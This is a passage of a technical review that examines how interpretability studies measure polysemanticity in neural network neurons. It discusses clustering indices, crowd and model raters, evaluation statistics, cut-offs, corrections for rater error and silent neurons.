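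Llama's neurons scored low in every layer tested, often close to the scores for five random descriptions. If every description were accurate, most of these neurons would respond to several very different things. Another test in the same paper makes this doubtful. Gemini wrote new texts to fit each description, and the researchers measured how well the neuron's activation distinguished these from ordinary text. The table gives the results as AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

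| Descriptions tested | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 XL, using other neurons' descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The average description of a Llama neuron was no better than a description of the wrong neuron in GPT-2 XL. Five inaccurate descriptions will usually differ from one another, so they lower the score just as polysemanticity does. The GPT-2 XL scores are more credible because the descriptions of its neurons were better.

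A co-author also labelled the clusters for six neurons, without seeing Gemini's labels, and rated how varied they were. The ratings correlated highly with PRISM's scores. However, six neurons is a very small sample, and because the co-author worked from PRISM's clusters, the comparison did not test whether the clusters made sense.

### How the number of clusters changes the score

K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests. Suppose two descriptions of the same meaning have a similarity of 0.8 and two descriptions of different meanings have a similarity of 0.3:

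| Neuron | Clusters | PRISM score |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | any number | 0.80 |
| Two meanings | 2, one for each meaning | 0.30 |
| Two meanings | 5, split 3 and 2 | 0.50 |
| Two meanings | 5, split 4 and 1 | 0.60 |
| Five meanings | 5, one for each meaning | 0.30 |
| Ten meanings | 5, each described by a different meaning | 0.30 |

With five clusters, the same two-meaning neuron can score 0.50 or 0.60, depending on how the clusters form. With two clusters it scores 0.30, as low as a neuron with ten meanings. A cut-off chosen for one number of clusters would not work for another. The researchers leave the effect of changing the number of clusters to future work.

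The encoder can also affect the result, because it reads a whole excerpt of up to 512 tokens, while the neuron may respond to only one word. A neuron that detects the word "over" could end up with clusters about cricket, cooking and law. The activating words are bracketed in Gemini's input, so it can correct for this by giving each cluster the same description, as it did for a neuron whose descriptions nearly all mentioned units of time. But the prompt also instructs Gemini to look for overarching concepts and not just list the bracketed words. For a neuron that does detect one word, that instruction encourages descriptions of the surrounding topics, which would make the neuron look more polysemantic than it is.

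### The Polysemanticity Index

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* clusters the image patches that most activate each vision neuron and compares the results with chance. The method uses CLIP to turn a neuron's top 50 patches into vectors, then groups them into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separates the patches best. It then calculates three quantities.

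The first, S, measures how separate the clusters are. For each patch, a is the average distance to the other patches in its cluster, and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. S is the average over all patches of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The second, Q, measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images the patches came from:

Q = 2 × I(y; l) / (H(y) + H(l))

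Here y stands for the class labels, l for the cluster labels, I for the information they share, and H for the information in each. Q is 1 if clusters and classes match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

The third, D, measures how easily the clusters can be named. For each cluster, CLIP finds the two closest phrases from a list of 1,602, and D is the average gap between the best match and the second best.

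Each quantity then needs a null model, which is scrambled data that shows what value to expect by chance. If 20 scrambled versions have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the calibrated value of S is

Ŝ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S − μ)/σ))

Q and D get the same treatment, and the index is the product of all three:

PSI = Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂

A neuron exactly at chance level on all three would score 0.5³ = 0.125, and the highest possible score is 1.

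The researchers scored neurons in the last two blocks of a ResNet-50. A randomly chosen real neuron has a higher index than a randomly chosen scrambled one 98.7% of the time in the last block and 94.0% of the time in the block before. These percentages show that real neurons' top patches have more structure than scrambled data, which would also be true of many monosemantic neurons, so they don't measure the share of neurons that are polysemantic. The paper sets no cut-off for calling a neuron polysemantic.

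None of the three quantities measures whether the clusters have unrelated meanings. A neuron that responds to dogs could have one cluster for poodles and another for huskies. The clusters would be separate, match the class labels and have clear names, so the index would be high for a neuron most people would call monosemantic. The paper's low-scoring example is a neuron for dog faces whose clusters differ mainly in pose, which is harder to name than breed. Its high-scoring example, neuron 1680, is a more convincing case of two meanings because it divides almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage.

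This also complicates the researchers' conclusion that polysemanticity increases with depth, which they base on the higher index in the last block. Neurons near the output of a classifier should align better with its classes, which would raise Q even if they had no more meanings than earlier neurons.

For ten high-scoring neurons, the researchers also replaced the most activating patch in an image. The activation rose when the new patch came from the same cluster and fell when it came from the neuron's other cluster. This shows that the clusters have different effects, but it is weaker evidence for two meanings, because a neuron that responds strongly to both things should stay active when one replaces the other.

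### What counts as chance

The paper describes a null model for S that applies the same random rotation to all 50 vectors. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, as the paper notes, so it should also leave S unchanged. Every neuron would then be at chance level, with Ŝ close to 0.5. Yet the paper reports that Ŝ alone perfectly distinguished real from scrambled neurons in the last block. The calculation must have differed from the description, which makes the absolute values of the index hard to interpret.

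Other null models would also change the result. Suppose a neuron has S = 0.15, with Q̂ and D̂ both at 0.9. With made-up but plausible values for each null model, the index would be:

| Null model | μ | σ | Ŝ | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors scattered in random directions | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Random patches from the same photographs | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Patches that all show one concept | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

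Almost any set of real images is more clustered than random vectors, so exceeding the first null model is only weak evidence of polysemanticity. The third null model is the most relevant, because a polysemantic neuron's patches should be more divided than pictures of a single concept.

Rankings of neurons are also unstable. The researchers compared the ranking from 50 patches with rankings from fewer. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was about 0.21 with ten patches and 0.42 with 40. They describe the ranking as robust to reasonable changes, but a correlation of 0.42 after removing only a fifth of the patches suggests otherwise. When they changed CLIP's text encoder, the correlation between the old and new D values was only 0.21. Any list of the most polysemantic neurons in this network would therefore depend heavily on the number of patches and the text encoder.

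### One spelling with two senses

Neuron 895 in Geva and colleagues' model responds to "press" in sentences about pushing buttons and in sentences about journalists. A method that groups texts by topic could count these as two meanings, even though the neuron may only be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* uses 407 English words with at least two distinct senses to investigate how often this happens.

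The researchers compared the MLP activations for pairs of sentences of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

If neurons followed meaning, synonyms should produce more similar activations than two senses of one word. The reverse was true in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for two senses of the same word and 0.076 for synonyms. To express the size of the effect, the researchers divide this difference by the gap between the most and least similar kinds of pair:

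R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word and meaning − different word and meaning)

R fell from 0.74 in GPT-2's first layer to 0.29 in its last, so spelling matters less in later layers but never stops mattering.

The earlier figure of 67.3%, for GPT-2, comes from a separate test on individual neurons. The researchers first looked for form detectors, which respond reliably to one word and more strongly to it than to others. They then measured how well each one distinguishes between two senses, A and B:

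sense selectivity = |average for A − average for B| / standard deviation within each sense

The researchers call the 67.3% of form detectors that scored below 0.5 "sense-blind". Almost none scored above 2, the threshold for a sense-selective neuron. With about ten sentences per sense, a neuron with no preference would still score above 0.5 about a quarter of the time by chance, so the true share of sense-blind form detectors could be higher.

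The selection method helps explain the near absence of sense-selective neurons. To qualify as a form detector, a neuron had to respond consistently to every sentence containing the word. A neuron that responded much more strongly to one sense would tend to fail this test. The researchers argue that their selection is independent because it doesn't use sense labels, but the consistency requirement still favours neurons that don't distinguish between senses.

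Shared spelling clearly affects measures of overlap. Among inputs that activated the neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of pairs contained the same word. The researchers deliberately chose only words with several senses, so the figure would probably be lower in ordinary text.

The effect on a count of neurons was much smaller. Correcting a standard polysemanticity score for spelling removed the polysemantic label from 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2, and from an average of 10.4% across layers. A correction of this size would lower an estimate of 60% polysemantic neurons to between 54% and 56%. The researchers call their correction conservative because it covered only the 50 strongest form detectors for each word.

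### Overlap between lists of neurons

Haider and colleagues sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and rank the units in GPT-2's hidden vectors by how strongly each class activates them. They count a unit as salient for a class if it ranks in the top 30%, and as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one class. The lists of salient units for positive and negative reviews overlapped by more than 60%, which they describe as a high degree of polysemanticity.

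Some overlap would occur by chance. If each list were a random 30% of the units, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of all units would be on both. That is 30% of each list, so an overlap of 60% is twice the chance level. If the researchers instead divided the shared units by all the units on either list, the chance level would be 9/(30 + 30 − 9) ≈ 18%, and 60% would be more than three times as high. The overlap is above chance either way, but much less striking than it would be if the chance level were zero.

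With more classes, the definition becomes easier to meet. If the lists were random and independent, the share of units salient for at least two of c classes would be

1 − 0.7ᶜ − c × 0.3 × 0.7ᶜ⁻¹

| Dataset | Classes | Units polysemantic by chance |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 9% |
| AG News topics | 4 | 35% |
| DBpedia article types | 14 | 95% |

A study that used this definition with 14 classes would therefore find nearly every unit polysemantic, even if the lists were random.

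The lists would also overlap more than independent lists even if no unit were polysemantic. Some units have large activations for almost any text and will appear on every list without responding to anything in particular. Positive and negative reviews both discuss actors, plots and directors, so a unit that responds to film criticism would be salient for both classes and count as polysemantic, although it has one meaning.

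Haider and colleagues also tested the effect of removing salient units. In Llama-3.2-3B, setting the 30% of units most salient for one news topic to zero lowered accuracy on that topic by 93 percentage points and on the other topics by 66. When they zeroed a unit only while its activation was in the topic's usual range, accuracy on the other topics fell by 48 points. The topics appear to depend on many of the same units, although removing nearly a third of a layer could harm most tasks, whatever the units represent. The narrower intervention does less damage partly because it changes fewer activations.

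Comparing two random halves of the positive reviews would give a better baseline for the 60% overlap. The lists from the two halves would differ only through sampling noise. If they overlapped by 95%, the 60% overlap between positive and negative reviews would suggest that many units distinguish between the two.

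## What happens when the dataset or the rater changes

Published estimates come from different networks, datasets and raters, so the difference between two of them rarely has a single cause. A few experiments keep the neuron the same and change only the dataset, the rater or the statistic.

### One neuron in four text collections

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most activate neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets could have written a simple, convincing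 description of the neuron, but the three descriptions would have had nothing in common.

The researchers use "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces to represent a whole sentence. These coordinates are not neurons under Gurnee and colleagues' definition.

To find out how common the effect was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and looked for patterns. A set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones. Any property shared by at least three of the sentences counted as a pattern, including topic, wording or length. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

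| Collection | Sentences | Neurons | Random directions | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 9 |
| Online novels | 198,085 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 624,712 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 27 of 33 (82%) | 4 of 29 (14%) |

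Random directions in BERT were as interpretable as its neurons. A study that tested only the neurons could therefore have reported that 80% of them are interpretable without showing much about individual neurons. In AlexNet, by contrast, rotating a layer removed 80% of the unique detectors.

The patterns also changed with the dataset. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. A neuron with one stable meaning would have had one pattern. The average may come from very few neurons, because the table's count of 25 neurons seems to be a count of sentence sets. If annotators saw one set from each of the four datasets for every neuron, there were only six or seven neurons.

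The collection also affected the pass rate. For neurons and random directions combined, annotators agreed on a pattern in 5 of 12 sets from novels and 42 of 46 sets from the other collections. These samples are small, but they suggest that the same test on the same model could give a much lower pass rate with fiction than with Wikipedia.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how narrow each dataset is. A simple classifier could usually tell from a sentence's vector which dataset it came from, so the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore of different kinds in each dataset.

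A neuron's top examples from different collections often differ in activation strength too. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron less than any of the ten from the other. Part of the change in meaning may therefore come from comparing strong activations with moderate ones. Pooling the collections would not solve this, because the top examples would then come mostly from whichever collection activates the neuron most strongly.

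Narrow datasets explain why the patterns differ, but not why patterns appear at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction may be neighbours that share a topic. To test this, the researchers compared the similarity among a neuron's top sentences with the similarity between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without. The difference is statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that most patterns arise this way. But both overlaps are very small, so although the test supports their explanation, it doesn't show how many patterns the explanation accounts for.

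A few unusual sentences also appeared on many lists. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 10% of sentences did not eliminate the effect.

Some neurons did follow the same words everywhere. The researchers divided each collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of pairs of a neuron and a word. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in any one collection, and for 1.9% in all four. If the collections were unrelated, the expected share for all four would be

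0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278 ≈ 0.5%

The words that most often passed in all four were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", which an annotator reading ten sentences about songs would hardly notice.

The annotators also contributed to the illusion. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the set's two annotators saw a pattern. One annotator found about 0.6 patterns per set and another found 1.6, although the annotators did not all read the same sets.

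A rating based on a single corpus describes how a neuron behaves on that kind of text, so it can make a neuron with several meanings look monosemantic. But a pattern that changes between corpora does not prove polysemanticity, because random directions, which nobody would expect to have meanings of their own, show the same changes.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believe the same thing happens there. They called for replications with other models and with vectors for single tokens. One cannot infer from the size of the effect in BERT's sentence vectors how large it would be for the MLP neurons of newer language models.

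In vision, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used Network Dissection to label the same neurons with two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 69 (56%) received very different concepts from the two datasets. The researchers checked whether polysemantic neurons were responsible and concluded that they were not, because only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 for both concepts. That makes a strong second meaning unlikely in most cases, but a second meaning could still fall below 0.04 if it were weak or involved large objects. Some labels probably changed because one dataset lacked the concept, just as Broden lacks room corners.

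### Errors in crowd ratings

People can disagree even when they see the same image and description. Oikarinen and colleagues based the 13% error rate in their 2025 crowd study on only five neurons, which they had picked for clear concepts such as "lizard". For the published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues ran a larger pilot with ten neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image, and the estimated error rate rose to 23%.

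Errors at that rate can greatly lower a neuron's score when the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron activates on exactly the 50 lizards in a set of 50,000 photographs, and a rater mislabels 23% of the images. The rater would correctly mark about 38 lizards and wrongly mark about 11,500 other images. The correlation between the rater's answers and the neuron's activations would be about 0.04, even though "lizard" describes the neuron perfectly. Real raters probably make fewer mistakes on photographs that look nothing like a lizard, but low scores in a crowd study can still come from the raters as well as the neurons.

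Rare concepts also make random sampling wasteful. If raters saw 180 of the 50,000 photographs, there would be about five chances in six that none showed a lizard. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text fits an image, to choose more informative images. They picked image x with a probability proportional to

|ā(x) × ĉ(x)|

where ā is the neuron's activation and ĉ is SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, both measured relative to their averages. A fifth of the sampling stayed uniform, in case SigLIP was wrong. When calculating the correlation, the researchers gave less weight to images that this method had made more likely to appear. It needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

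They also replaced majority voting with a calculation based on Bayes' rule, which takes into account how rare the concept is and how often raters err. With an error rate of 23% and a 5% prior chance that the concept is present, the rule gives these values for three raters:

| Raters who say "yes" | Majority vote | Estimated chance that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | present | 66% |
| 2 | present | 15% |
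| 1 | absent | 2% |

This cut the number of ratings needed to about a third. Together, the two techniques lowered the cost of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with five descriptions per neuron. Three raters judged 180 images for each description.

The remaining error is large. Based on the pilot, the researchers expected their estimates to be off by 20% to 25% on average, so a true correlation of 0.20 would typically be estimated 0.04 or 0.05 too high or too low. They also measured agreement between raters with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the transformer. On the pilot's neurons, crowd raters reached 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77. Careful raters can evidently agree much better, although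 vague descriptions account for some of the disagreement.

The same raters' answers gave considerably different scores depending on how they were combined. For the best description method, the transformer's average correlation was 0.12 with majority voting, 0.10 with the Bayesian rule and a fixed prior, and 0.25 when SigLIP's estimates served as the prior. That description method also uses SigLIP, which may have raised its score in the last case. It came first under every rule, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than any individual score.

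### Statistics that miss a bad description

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests the statistics themselves. It starts with a description that fits a neuron and changes its labels in two ways. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it, as if the description were too broad. A useful statistic should fall in both tests, and it passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

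Suppose a neuron activates on 100 of 100,000 images and the original description fits exactly those 100. Precision and recall mean the same thing here as they do for OpenAI's descriptions.

| Statistic | Exact description | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
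| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because almost all the images neither activate the neuron nor fit the description, and these count as correct answers. Balanced accuracy also hardly changes when labels are added, since 100 mistakes are a tiny fraction of 99,900 inactive images. Statistics fail mainly because neurons activate so rarely. For simulated neurons that activate on more than 10% of inputs, every statistic except recall passed the extra-labels test.

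Only five of the 18 statistics clearly passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Recall and AUC failed when the description was too broad. Precision failed when the description was too narrow, as did the difference in average activation between inputs that fit the description and inputs that don't. Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, failed both tests.

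Several earlier results used statistics that fail at least one of the two tests. Ratings of top examples measure only recall. OpenAI used correlation, but on a mixture of top and random excerpts. When the researchers sampled in a similar way, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling. They think this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores among OpenAI's best-explained neurons. Network Dissection's IoU passes both tests, though its vocabulary has problems.

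The missing-labels test matters most for polysemanticity. If a neuron responds to cats and cars, the description "cat" covers only some of its activations but still has perfect precision. Researchers who relied on precision could therefore count many polysemantic neurons as fully explained.

The researchers also tested which statistics rank correct descriptions above wrong ones, using neurons whose correct description is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation scored 0.88, recall 0.67, and correlation with top and random examples 0.66, so ordinary correlation is the safest of these for comparing descriptions.

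### People and models as judges

Language models have replaced human raters in many studies, and several recent papers compare the two directly. Most of these papers use learned features instead of neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed judges five short texts, four of which activated a feature, and asked them to pick the one that did not, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Nobody had to describe the feature, so a bad description could not affect the result.

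The researchers did the human trials themselves, on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. Across features, human accuracy correlated at 0.84 with that of Claude Sonnet 3.5, but only at 0.64 with that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Each person saw only three to five trials per feature in that comparison, so these figures are imprecise.

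Judges can rank features similarly and still report different percentages. If a model scored every feature 15 points lower than people did, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, but the prevalence figures would still differ. People mostly scored the features higher than Claude did. About a third of the features had a human score above 80%, and fewer would pass that cut-off with Claude as the judge.

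Agreement also depends on how it is measured. In *C²R* (2026), three people described 30 features from Gemma-2-2B and predicted their activations, following the same steps as GPT-5-mini. The model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the model's scores and theirs was 0.74. Perhaps most predictions were easy, and the few disagreements were on the features that were hardest to judge.

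People can also agree on a feature's name but disagree about when it activates. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked people and a Gemma model to describe two vision features and predict their activations. Most people identified "branches" and "water", as Gemma did, but their predictions varied widely in accuracy. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. That small study examined how a model routes tokens to its specialised subnetworks, which is a different task from judging neurons.

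For vision neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues provide a newer comparison of automated and human ratings than Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's check of their automated score. They used SigLIP in place of human raters to evaluate neuron descriptions. Its error was only about 15% higher than that of their human study, and the same description method scored best. But that method's average correlation on ResNet-50 was 0.24 with SigLIP and 0.13 with the crowd's answers and a fixed prior. Although the crowd's answers covered a random sample of 100 neurons and SigLIP's covered the whole layer, sampling alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

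### Measured and inferred effects

Researchers have tested the same units on different datasets to measure how their apparent meaning changes, both in BERT's sentence vectors and in one set of vision neurons. They have also measured how often crowd raters make mistakes, how the pooling rule changes a score, and which statistics fail to detect a bad description. They have measured agreement between people and language models too, but mainly on learned features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons.

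The idea that these factors contribute to the gaps between published percentages is an inference. For example, Mu and Andreas's 31% and La Rosa and colleagues' 85% could differ because the studies used different judges and labels, as well as different activation ranges. Even the three SoLU raters may have judged different neurons.

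## How the cut-off, the sample and the denominator set the percentage

Two studies could give every neuron the same score and still publish different percentages, because turning scores into a percentage requires a cut-off and a total to divide by. With a cut-off t, the reported share is

S(t) = (neurons with a score above t) / (neurons counted)

Plotting S(t) against t gives a falling curve, and a published percentage is one point on it. The steeper the curve at that point, the more a small change in t changes the percentage.

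### A cut-off in a model with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features a real network represents. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) avoids this problem by using synthetic data with 512 known features, each usually present in one example out of 64. A random projection compresses the 512 values into 64 numbers, and a small network, typically with 1,024 neurons, learns to recover the original values.

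The researchers could then switch on one feature at a time, at full strength, and record how each neuron responded. If h_i(F_j) is the activation of neuron i when only feature j is present, the neuron's score is

r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j)))

This score is the neuron's strongest response divided by the sum of its responses to all 512 features, ignoring negative responses. The constant δ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero, so a neuron that never responds scores 0. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two scores 0.5.

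Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if r is above 0.999, which means its responses to all other features add up to less than about a thousandth of its strongest response. They describe the exact cut-off as arbitrary, but it makes little difference here. Their cumulative curve, which shows the share of neurons below each value of r, has a sharp spike at r = 1 because many neurons respond to exactly one feature.

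In one model, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, so 513 of the 1,024 neurons (50.1%) were monosemantic. The other four features had neurons with scores between 0.9 and 0.999. Counting one neuron for each of these would raise the share only to 50.5%.

Even with known features, the score loses some information. A neuron that responds at 1.0 to one feature and 0.5 to another has r = 0.67. A neuron that responds at 1.0 to one feature and 0.001 to each of the other 511 has r = 0.66. The first has a clear second meaning, while the second has only faint background activity. Only a cut-off between 0.66 and 0.67 would separate them, and it would wrongly class the first as monosemantic and the second as polysemantic.

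### Scores with and without a gap

Imagine a network where half the neurons score below 0.2 and half above 0.9, and another where the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| Cut-off | Share above it, with a gap | Share above it, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 20% |

In the first network, any cut-off in the gap gives the same answer. In the second, the cut-off decides the answer.

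The published scores for real networks mostly lack such a gap. Many neurons score near Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, which is close to the average best score of 0.059 in Mu and Andreas's network. OpenAI's cut-off of 0.8 is far out in the tail. Lowering it to 0.72 would more than double the share of neurons that pass, though the increase would be only about one percentage point.

A baseline can help in choosing a cut-off. Chen calculated that, on OpenAI's data, a predictor given each excerpt's average activation but no information about individual tokens would score 0.288 on average. A description that scores 0.3 may therefore do little more than identify the right excerpts, while a score of 0.8 is well above what that information usually provides.

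### Noisy scores have longer tails

Random error in the scores of individual neurons can change a percentage even if it leaves the average alone. Errors push some neurons up and others down, which spreads the scores out and puts more of them beyond a high cut-off. If R is the reliability of the scores, meaning the part of their variance that reflects real differences between neurons, then

true spread = √R × observed spread

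If the observed scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 6.7% of neurons will score above 0.8. But if the reliability of the scores is 0.5, the true standard deviation is about 0.14, and only 1.7% of neurons have true scores above 0.8. Testing each neuron on more examples would correct this overestimate, but testing more neurons would not.

A reliability of 0.5 may be too high. Van der Ben and colleagues redrew the examples for learned features and estimated a reliability of 0.07 to 0.18 for a test in which a language model picks out the texts that activate a feature. For a similar test on marked tokens, they estimated 0.16 and 0.35. On most of their measures, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance. They did not test neurons, so the size of the effect on neuron scores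 is unknown.

### Correcting for rater error

Yes-or-no ratings have a similar problem. Epidemiologists have a standard correction for it, which they use to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains how the correction works.

For neurons, sensitivity is the share of monosemantic neurons that a rater passes, and specificity is the share of all other neurons that the rater fails. If the true monosemantic share is p, the rater will pass

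observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term counts correct passes and the second counts false ones. Solving for p gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies this to the 35% from the SoLU study. Its last column gives the share of passes that are correct, using the formula sensitivity × p / observed share from *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

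| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 36% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 10% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 55% | 6% |

No study has measured these error rates for people who rate neurons, so the values here are illustrative. In the first row, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, so the percentage is almost right even though nearly a fifth of the passes are wrong.

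The observed share rules out some error rates. If a rater does better than chance and passes 35% of neurons, specificity must be at least 0.65, because a lower value would push the total above 35%. This still leaves a wide range of possible error rates. For example, the strict SoLU rater passed about 20% of standard neurons and the other two about 40%, but both results fit a true share of 30% if the strict rater had a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97, and the others had 0.90 and 0.81.

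The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sample of 240 neurons, the 35% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The divisor is 0.5 in the second row of the table, so the margin doubles to about 12 points and the corrected estimate of 10% has a range of 0% to 22%.

Uncertainty about the error rates widens the range further. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

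*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* comes closest to measuring these rates. Crowd workers saw 20 image patches and said how many themes they contained. In the control questions, the patches were equally likely to come from one neuron with a clear theme or from a mix of two such neurons. The researchers discarded results with an accuracy below 72%, which left 85 of 108.

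At exactly 72% accuracy, sensitivity and specificity would add up to about 1.44, but the corrected percentage also depends on how that total is split between them. An observed 35% would become 16% if both were 0.72, and 57% if sensitivity were 0.54 and specificity 0.90. The control questions also used unusually clear neurons, so workers probably made more mistakes on ordinary ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often raters are wrong about whether a single image contains a concept. We can't infer from those error rates how often raters are wrong about a neuron.

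### Neurons that never activate

Researchers also have to decide what to do with neurons that stay at zero throughout their dataset. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, code and medical abstracts.

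In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never activated. All the silent neurons were in the first half of the network. The 350-million-parameter model had none, possibly because it applies LayerNorm at a different point from the other models.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, of which 700 are silent, and 105 of the other 300 pass a test for interpretability. The pass rate is 35% among active neurons and 10.5% among all neurons. Someone who treated every failure as polysemantic would get 65% using the first denominator and 89.5% using the second, although the extra failures are all silent neurons.

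The size of the silent group depends on how much text the researchers use. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some silent neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. A neuron that activates at random, on average once per 100 million tokens, has an 82% chance of staying silent for 20 million tokens. With more text, some neurons would move from the silent group to the active one.

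OPT uses the ReLU nonlinearity, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. Many other models have no natural dividing line between active and inactive neurons. In the language model studied in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025), every neuron is active on every input. For models like this, researchers have to choose a cut-off for counting a neuron as active.

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, defined the active neurons as the smallest group that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance of all neurons. They trained small networks with 4,096 neurons on artificial data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the answer. They called a neuron specialised if its weights lined up closely with the directions that matter for one cluster. They then measured how much of a specialised neuron's activation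 energy, or squared activation, came from that cluster:

M = energy from its own cluster / total energy from all 25 clusters

The table counts a specialised neuron as monosemantic if M is above 0.5. Multiplying the study's average percentages gives the last two columns.

| Nonlinearity | Active neurons | Monosemantic share of specialised neurons | Of active neurons | Of all 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
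| ReLU | 3,879 | 66% | 10% | 9.8% |
| GELU | 431 | 46% | 36% | 3.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 96% | 42% | 4.2% |
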